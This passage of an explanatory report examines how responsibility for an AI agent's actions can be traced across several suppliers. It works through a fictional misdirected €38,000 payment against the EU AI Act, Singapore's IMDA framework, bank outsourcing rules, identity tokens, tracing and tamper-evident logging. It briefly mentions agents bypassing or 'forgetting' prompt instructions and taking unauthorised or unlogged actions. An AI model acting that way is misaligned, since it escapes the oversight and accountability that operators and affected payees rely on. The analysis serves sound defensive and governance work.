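Suppose the shortlisting agent checks applicants' qualifications in an outside database, and a connector drops the note that a degree is still awaiting confirmation. Article 12 requires the provider to build the agent to log relevant events, but it has no general list of what to record at each handoff, so the log might show the database's reply without showing that part of it was missing. Under Article 25, the connector's supplier would owe information to the provider, but the person who authorised the agent would have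 no direct claim to it. The provider must keep any logs on its own servers for six months, while Article 26 requires a deployer to keep only the logs it controls.

The Act does more to protect the authoriser from an impossible job. Article 26 requires that whoever oversees a high-risk system have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so a company could not just name the finance manager as overseer and blame her later. Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But Anthropic's study of paid testers suggests that a provider can meet a design requirement without making people attentive.

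The Omnibus postponed some duties, but providers of systems that interact directly with people still have transparency obligations, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Customers benefit from knowing that they are dealing with an AI, but that knowledge doesn't help anyone find the step that failed.

### Does the Act cover tools chosen during a run?

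The Act's categories are based on somebody assembling a system, having it assessed and then selling or using it. An orchestrator that finds its own tools doesn't fit that sequence. For example, the shortlisting agent might find a service that rates applicants' personalities from their photographs and start using it.

The service is not a deployer, because it is not using the agent. It may be the provider of its own AI system, but it didn't build the agent and may not know that anyone is using its ratings to reject applicants. The closest category is in Article 25, which covers suppliers of tools, services and components "used or integrated" in a high-risk system. Such a supplier needs a written agreement with the system's provider. The agent may have accepted standard terms to get access to the service, but those are unlikely to specify the information and technical access that the provider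 needs. The article also exempts most tools released under free and open-source licences, including many of the connectors that agents use.

The new tool could also amount to a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects whether the system complies. Whoever makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. That would be the company if its engineers had connected the tool, but if the model found the tool unaided, it is unclear who made the change. The agent's provider could say that the company was using the agent under its own authority. The company could reply that the provider had designed the agent to look for tools, so the provider had planned for the change.

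The company's reply is better. A provider who lets a hiring agent use any service it finds has made that choice in advance, and would struggle to show that the agent is accurate and robust when nobody knows which services it will use. The Act probably pushes providers of high-risk agents towards a fixed list of tools, with an agreement for each. That would also give the authoriser a list of the companies involved, although no article requires it for that purpose.

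Companies already try to settle their roles under the EU AI Act by declaring them. DataRobot, which sells AI software, describes itself as a component supplier under Article 25. That would give it a duty to cooperate, but not the longer list of duties that a provider has. The description may be accurate, but a company's role under the Act depends on what it does rather than how it describes itself.

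A disclaimer can have more effect elsewhere in the same article. A company that uses a general-purpose agent to select job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in A's terms could therefore leave a customer with a provider's duties and no right to A's documentation. This is defensible because the customer would have ignored a clear warning, but customers who bought the agent without legal advice are the most likely to miss that sentence.

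Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The guidelines may settle some doubtful cases before December 2027.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is voluntary guidance from Singapore that specifically addresses AI agents and applies to the finance manager's kind of work. It reached version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and IMDA updated it on 5 June.

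One of the four parts of IMDA's framework covers making humans "meaningfully accountable". IMDA starts from the position that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It then considers how they can fulfil that responsibility when several companies are involved and people tend to trust a system that has worked well before.

IMDA suggests that organisations divide the duties among four groups. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they can access. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Security teams set the basic protections, and users follow the rules and report problems. PwC Singapore, the subject of one of the framework's case studies, divides duties in a similar way for an agent that drafts reports. The project owner is accountable for whether the task suits an agent, while the technical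 team, rather than users, watches for changes to the models. Under this division, the finance manager would be accountable for the decision to let an agent pay invoices, and her company's engineers would be accountable for not knowing about compaction.

IMDA recommends that organisations' contracts with outside suppliers make clear who is responsible for what. It also recommends asking suppliers to disclose what the agent can do and to provide technical features such as logs of tool calls and access history. If a supplier cannot provide these features, the organisation should consider building its own or giving the agent a narrower task. The drug company MSD is stricter and requires agents built into a supplier's software to stay within that supplier's platform by default. That policy would have ruled out the payment agent, which works only by combining several companies' services.

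IMDA says organisations should consider requiring human approval for irreversible actions such as payments. It wants approval requests to be short but to make the risk clear, and suggests tracking how often reviewers reject requests and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are approving requests without reading them, though that is hard to confirm without planting errors to see whether reviewers notice.

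IMDA's most useful advice for the misdirected payment is to prefer controls in the surrounding system to instructions in a prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget". It also recommends blocking an action by default when the approval process fails. A company that applied that default to the name check would have held the payment when no score arrived.

In another case study, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the director of human resources issues a digital authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent can use and the most it can transfer. Special hardware then blocks any action outside those limits. These controls are much stronger than an instruction in a prompt, but an outdated account number could still get through if nothing in the authorised data contradicted it.

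IMDA's framework gives the authoriser good questions to ask, but it doesn't require suppliers to answer them. If A refuses to share its logs, she can't use the framework to compel it, but she can use it to persuade her director to lower the limit or find another supplier. Latham & Watkins advises companies in Singapore to put logging, disclosure and audit rights into their contracts. If the supplier agrees to those terms, the company can enforce them.

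### Outsourcing rules for banks

Financial regulators have dealt with long chains of suppliers for years. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, said in a 2021 supervisory statement on outsourcing and third-party risk that a firm remains fully accountable for its regulatory obligations when it outsources a task. The firm's board and senior managers cannot outsource their own responsibilities either. If the finance manager worked for a British bank, the bank could not excuse a failure to the regulator by blaming supplier D's connector.

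That duty is demanding, but the regulator also expects contracts for material outsourcing to give the bank, its auditors and the regulator itself rights to access, audit and information. Outsourcing is material if its failure could seriously affect the bank or its ability to meet its obligations. If the supplier passes important work to a subcontractor, the bank should have equivalent rights with the subcontractor. Under such contracts, the finance manager's colleagues could compare D's log with the scoring service's log and find the dropped score. None of the other instruments would reliably allow an ordinary deployer to do this.

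The rules also give banks more bargaining power with suppliers. A supplier can easily refuse one small customer that asks to see its logs, but it is harder to refuse every bank in the country when the regulator requires them all to ask for much the same thing. Banks may also share the cost of an audit, which makes the right to audit more practical for smaller banks.

But the bank owes this accountability to its regulator, so a customer who loses money still has to rely on contract or negligence. The strictest expectations may not cover some suppliers. For example, buying data from C may not count as outsourcing, although the regulator still expects the bank to manage significant risks from suppliers that fall outside that category. And if the bank classed the payment agent as a minor convenience, its contract might lack the full audit rights it later needs.

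Banks are also expected to assess an important supplier before they sign a contract with it. A bank cannot do that for a service that an agent discovers during a run, so to meet this expectation, it would have to restrict an agent doing important work to suppliers the bank has already approved. The agent would lose some flexibility, but an investigator would know which companies to ask for records.

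## What records would connect an action to those responsible for it?

A bank that restricts its agent to approved suppliers will know whom to ask after a failure, but the suppliers can only hand over the records they kept. In the case of the misdirected payment, six short entries would be enough to expose all three faults. Different companies would have to keep these entries, and someone would have to be able to combine them.

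### A record of the misdirected payment

For every handoff, an investigator needs the run's identifier, the component and its version, its input and output, the authority it acted under, and the time. The payment and the record below are both fictional. Every entry would also contain the same run identifier, such as 7F3A.

| Time | Component and version | Input | Output | Authority | Kept by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
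| 10:02:11 | B's invoice reader, 4.1 | The invoice | Payee's name, €38,000 | Read one invoice | B and A |
| 10:02:15 | C's registry, entry last confirmed 16 months ago | Payee's name | The old account number | Look up one supplier | C and A |
| 10:02:40 | A's orchestrator, 2.8, during compaction | Full history with the hold instruction | Summary without it | The manager's mandate | A |
| 10:02:44 | Scoring service, 7.0 | Name and account number | Score of 12 out of 100 | Check one account, for D | Scoring service and D |
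| 10:02:45 | D's connector, 1.9 | Reply with a score of 12 | Reply without a score | Check one account, for A | D |
| 10:02:49 | E's payment API, 3.2 | Order to pay €38,000 | Transfer complete | Pay one approved invoice | E and A |

The connector's entry shows that the score was lost there, because the score appears in the input but not the output. Only D can keep that entry. If D kept nothing, an investigator could still compare the scoring service's output with the reply that reached A. Only A can detect the lost instruction, and it would have to save the text from before and after compaction to do so.

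C's entry is less direct evidence that the account number was outdated. It shows which number C supplied and how long C had gone without confirming it, but someone still has to compare that number with the payee's real one. C would also have to keep the old number after correcting it, and any message from the payee about the change.

The records also need to show when each step happened. A's log shows that compaction came after the registry lookup and before the name check, which makes A's summary the failing step under Chen and colleagues' definition. Clocks at different companies need to agree, for example to establish whether D had released a faulty update before the agent called D's connector.

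Many companies would struggle to produce such a record. Amazon Web Services' *Incident Response Preparation AI Systems* (2026), slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists prompt logs, model version histories and traces of agents' decisions among the evidence that customers lack. The slides state, "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist."

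### Which agent, and for whom?

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) contains an early proposal for connecting agents to people. An agent would attach an identifier to its important outputs, which could be a single line in the header of an API request. The identifier would lead to an "agent card" that describes the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. The company running the agent and the providers of its tools would both keep activity logs. A regulator who received a complaint could look up the identifier and ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

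Chan and colleagues called for more research rather than immediate adoption. Their plan works best when one company runs the whole agent, and they acknowledge that a user may combine systems from several companies, none of which seems important enough alone to justify such measures. The payment agent fits this description well, since few regulators would worry about D's connector.

An identifier is also useless if the agent logs in as somebody else. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that people commonly share their own passwords and other credentials with agents. If the payment agent logs in to E's system with the finance manager's password, E's log records that she sent €38,000, whether she, the agent or a colleague who knew the password did it. If the agent uses an account that four departments share, the log only narrows the search to those departments. API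 keys have the same problem, because a key proves only that someone had it.

The borrowed password is worse than the shared account. An investigator can see that a shared account is ambiguous, but an entry that names the manager looks conclusive, so she could easily get the blame for a payment she never saw.

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, and linking them to the user or system that operates the agent. Amazon Web Services says each agent's identity should also have a human owner who understands both the technology and the business. The owner of the payment agent's identity need not be the finance manager, who understands only the business.

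The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) goes further and proposes tying a short-lived identity to a signature of the agent's current code and model. Software would check the signature before every critical operation. This would work for A's own code but less well for a model that A rents, because the provider can change the model without notice.

### Credentials that narrow at each step

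The manager's mandate covers every approved invoice under €50,000, but no component needs that much authority. For this run, A's orchestrator could receive a token limited to one invoice, €38,000 and ten minutes. It could then give C a token only for reading one supplier's bank details, and D a token for checking one account. If each token identifies the one it came from, an investigator can follow the tokens from any action back to the manager's mandate, and the tokens would also fill in the "authority" column.

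Part of this is already possible. NIST points out that OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting access, supports short-lived tokens with a narrow scope. An emerging specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to pass authority along a chain of people and agents, reducing it at each delegation. Another method requires anyone presenting a token to prove that they also hold a secret key, so a copied token is of little use to a thief. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

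A narrow token would probably have saved PocketOS's database, but it would not have stopped the misdirected payment, because E would still have received a valid order for €38,000. The token could also specify the payee's account number, but the orchestrator would have got that number from C.

### Joining the logs

Engineers can already use distributed tracing to follow one request through many services. The first program creates a trace identifier and sends it along with every request. Each service records its own step, with a start time, an end time and the identifier of the step that called it. Anyone with all these entries can rebuild the run as a tree. OpenTelemetry, a popular open standard for tracing, includes naming conventions for AI agents, which cover details such as the model a program asked for, the model that replied and the tool an agent called.

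In the misdirected payment, the tree would probably stop at A. Suppliers are free to discard an incoming identifier and start a new trace, and may do so for security. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces, which is enough to find a slow server but not to investigate a particular payment. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the text of prompts and replies by default because it can be large and confidential. Without that text, a trace would show that the orchestrator called E, but not that the hold instruction was missing.

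Two protocols now carry much of the traffic between agents and other systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in 2025 and later handed to the Linux Foundation, lets agents give tasks to one another. The table compares the contents of their messages with those of an OpenTelemetry trace.

| | MCP | A2A | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
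| Run identifier | One per request | One per task and one for a group of related tasks | One per trace |
| Component and version | Server's name and version | Agent's name, version and provider | Names of models, agents and tools |
| Input and output | Yes | Yes, but not the other agent's internal steps | Optional |
| Authority | Access token | Credentials sent with the request | No standard field for the mandate |
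| Time | Not in the request itself | On status updates | Start and end of each step |

MCP and A2A specify messages but do not require anyone to save them. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* that MCP relies on OAuth and a related login standard. A token could therefore show what the agent was allowed to do, but it might not identify the manager.

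Neither protocol requires a supplier to reveal which other companies it uses. D's connector could fully comply with MCP without mentioning the scoring service, and A2A by design does not expose the other agent's internal workings. But MCP lets a tool declare the format of its replies, so D and A could have used this feature to make the score a required field.

### Following a value to its source

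A log of handoffs shows what each component did, but not always which information it relied on. One remedy is to tag each piece of data. C could send the account number with a tag listing the registry entry it came from, the original source and the date it was last confirmed. Booth and colleagues propose tracking where prompts and input data came from, partly to help decide what an agent may do. Fixed code could use the confirmation date to block payments to any account that C had not confirmed for a year. This rule would have stopped the misdirected payment, but also delayed payments to suppliers who had kept the same bank for years.

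Tags are easy to lose when a language model handles the data. The model may copy the account number into a payment order without its tag. A's software could store the tag separately and match it to the number later, but matching becomes much harder once a model has summarised or recalculated the value. A tag also only identifies a source and can't show that the source was right.

### Protecting logs from alteration

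A supplier that faces a claim may be tempted to edit its log. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks logs by how well they guard against this. Anyone with access to an unprotected log can alter an entry unnoticed. In an append-only log, nobody can delete or reorder entries. In a hash-chained log, software computes a short fingerprint of each entry combined with the previous fingerprint, so changing one entry makes every later fingerprint wrong. The strongest logs also have digital signatures, which let an outsider check them without relying on the supplier's system.

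A company that controls its own signing key can rewrite a signed log and sign it again without being detected, unless someone outside the company has a copy of an earlier fingerprint. Nian and colleagues observe that signing a log after an accident protects it only from then on. A signature also doesn't make an entry true or complete. If D's connector never recorded the incoming score, D could present a validly signed log that shows no fault.

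Signed receipts would make this harder. When the scoring service sends its reply, the connector could return a signed fingerprint of what it received. D could not then deny receiving a score, and a receipt from A would prove that A got a reply without the score. Each handoff would leave evidence at two companies with opposing interests. The receipts would contain no bank details or prompts, but the companies would have to agree on a format first.

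### Measuring how complete a record is

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of whether a record identifies everyone behind an action. Each relevant step has a chain that runs from the component that carried it out back to the person or organisation whose authority it used. Attribution Completeness (AC) is the share of steps for which the record contains the whole chain:

AC = steps with a complete chain / all relevant steps

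Attribution Chain Depth (ACD) is the average number of links that an investigator can recover, counting from the component that carried out the step and stopping at the first gap:

ACD = total number of links recovered / all relevant steps

The misdirected payment involves four calls to outside services. The table shows how many links an investigator could recover from A's log if the agent uses an account shared by four departments, and how many if the agent has its own identity tied to the manager. For the second case, it also shows how many the investigator could recover from the logs of A and D together.

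| Step | Full chain | A's log, shared account | A's log, own identity | Logs of A and D, own identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | B, A, manager | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Look up the account | C, A, manager | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Check the name | Scoring service, D, A, manager | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Pay | E, A, manager | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **AC** | | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |
| **ACD** | | **1.5** | **2.25** | **3.25** |

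Giving the agent its own identity raises AC from 0 to 75 percent without help from suppliers. The remaining 25 percent requires D's log. The name check scores zero in A's log because the count starts at the scoring service, which the log does not identify. That score seems harsh, since the log does identify D, A and the manager.

A perfect AC would not reveal any of the three faults. AC measures principal attribution, so a log that identifies everyone but omits the score would still get 100 percent. It does not count compaction, because compaction is not a tool call, an approval or a delegation. Nian and colleagues therefore also require enough detail about each action, coverage of every phase of the run, protection against tampering, and enough information to determine whether the agent followed its rules. They prove that if a record never includes a field that a rule depends on, nobody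 can determine from that record whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many other events it contains. A's log alone would not show whether the payment broke the rule about low scores, but the scoring service's entry would.

Experiments with Aegis, a program that checks tool calls before they run, suggest that good records are practical. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call while producing signed, hash-chained records. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. But it only partly recorded responsibility, because it captured the component that acted and some details of the session but not the full chain of delegation.

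Nian and colleagues also tried to recover missing information by hiding statistical signals in the text each agent wrote. They could later use these signals to identify the author of 82 to 87 percent of the tokens. When they removed all the agents' identifiers, the method identified the right agent only 22 to 24 percent of the time, compared with at most about 4 percent for other methods. This may help with a report that several agents wrote, but an order to pay €38,000 has hardly any text to hide a signal in.

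Nian and colleagues have weaker evidence that current systems are inadequate. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, but a security flaw is not the same as a missing log. When they used a newer version of the scanner on another system, OpenClaw, automated sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. They built all the tools they tested and have not yet fully audited a working system.

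### Standards are still unfinished

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the aims as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity. The identity work has produced the most detail so far. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and how to link those actions to a human's authorisation. The paper drew more than 600 responses.

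In October NIST followed with ten principles for managing agents' identities. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the principles give every agent its own identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched it. They also call for minimal, temporary access and a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide with worked examples.

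Joining records across companies is the hardest part of the misdirected payment, and also the least developed. Booth and colleagues concentrated on agents inside organisations, where there is more control, and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* covers a talk by NIST's Ryan Galluzzo at the Authenticate 2026 conference. It concludes that people in the market have ideas about how to deliver evidence but have yet to work out what evidence to require, and when.

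### Objections to keeping so much

Detailed logs can contain a lot of personal data. A payment agent's log includes names and bank details, and an email agent's log could include most of an inbox. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents do much of people's work, information about the agents is also information about the people, which governments or companies could use for surveillance. They suggest limiting how much detail and how many records anyone can obtain, and requiring requesters to show a compelling need. These limits would work well for the misdirected payment, because the company needs only the entries for run 7F3A from C's files.

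Deletion is harder to reconcile with investigation. Chan and colleagues cite a Google "no-logging" arrangement under which the company kept logs for only 72 hours, but the payee might not notice its missing money for weeks. A supplier could keep the six fields for longer and delete most of the text, but an investigator would need that text to find the missing instruction.

Suppliers may also have legitimate secrets. A might regard its prompts as part of its product, and C might not want competitors to know where it buys its data. With receipts, they could keep a record private and still prove later that they had not altered it. In a dispute, a neutral expert could read the originals. This does not fully solve C's problem, since a customer may need to know C's source to judge whether the registry is reliable.

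Delay and expense are weaker objections. A delay of 8.3 milliseconds is trivial when a model takes seconds to reply. Storage needs can also be reduced, because an agent resends its whole prompt in every round. If each of 100 rounds adds 1,000 tokens, the prompts total about 5 million tokens, but only 100,000 are new. A could save just the additions and any summaries, then rebuild each prompt when someone needs it. The larger expense is probably getting small suppliers to change their software.

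Nobody will read all of these logs. BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, found that coding agents had issued about 1.28 million commands in four weeks in response to some 132,000 requests, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. An investigator doesn't need to read most of a log, because a complaint from the payee leads straight to one run. But failures that nobody complains about can go unnoticed in unread logs, as the false police tip did for 72 days in Anthropic's transcripts. Simple programs could check the logs for known kinds of fault. For example, a program could compare the replies D receives with those it sends and raise an alarm whenever a score disappears.

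The most serious objection is that each supplier decides what to record and has a reason to keep the records that clear it of blame. C might save proof that its server replied correctly but not the letter it failed to process. Receipts help with handoffs between companies, but not with events inside one company, such as A's compaction. For those events, customers need either a right to audit the supplier or a rule about what it must keep.

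### Logging, disclosure and investigation

Lawmakers could require companies to record the six fields at every handoff, at least for actions such as payments and deletions, so that the evidence would exist before anyone knew they needed it. The EU AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems are much narrower. A broad duty would burden a small company like D, and C may not even know that an agent is using its registry. There is also no common format. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill.

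Another option is to require disclosure after something goes wrong. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the attack on Hugging Face shows the need for better requirements to share information. But a duty to report incidents would do little in the case of the misdirected payment, because C, D and E would see nothing in their own logs that looked like an incident. Requiring suppliers to answer specific requests would be more useful. Anyone with a plausible claim could send D the run identifier, and D would have to return its entries for that run.

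Official US guidance is voluntary and has a different purpose. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten practices that NIST and two security agencies published on 16 October, mainly for organisations that train or test agents. They cover incident preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The guidance defines an incident as a significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the operator's controls, such as an unauthorised financial transaction. The misdirected payment might not qualify, because the manager had authorised payments of that size and no low score reached the orchestrator.

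Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that the guidance leaves victims exposed. Victims can partly protect themselves by keeping their own logs, as Hugging Face did. But the payee in the misdirected payment has no evidence except that the money didn't arrive.

Independent investigators can compare everyone's records and have no stake in the answer, but they need to start early because records can be lost. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends securing logs and recording model versions before a preferred explanation becomes the official account. In July, OpenAI's staff wiped the agents' first message board by rebuilding the software it ran on. A full investigation could easily cost more than €38,000, so it makes sense only for serious harm or a fault that affects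 many customers.

For ordinary losses, compulsory logging with a right to request the entries for one run seems the best of these options. The manager's company could then find all three faults without seeing records of anyone's other business. Disclosure and investigation are not good substitutes because both depend on someone having kept logs.

### What complete records cannot settle

Even a perfect log of run 7F3A covers only what passed through the software. If the payee says it phoned C with its new bank details and C denies it, the log can't show who is right. It could show what A's summary omitted, but probably not why the model left that sentence out. It would contain the manager's mandate, but not what she asked, or failed to ask, before she approved the agent.

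A log also cannot determine what the companies owed one another, because that depends on their contracts and the law. If the payee never told anyone about its new bank, complete records would show that C was not at fault, but A and D would still have to dispute the €38,000 between themselves.
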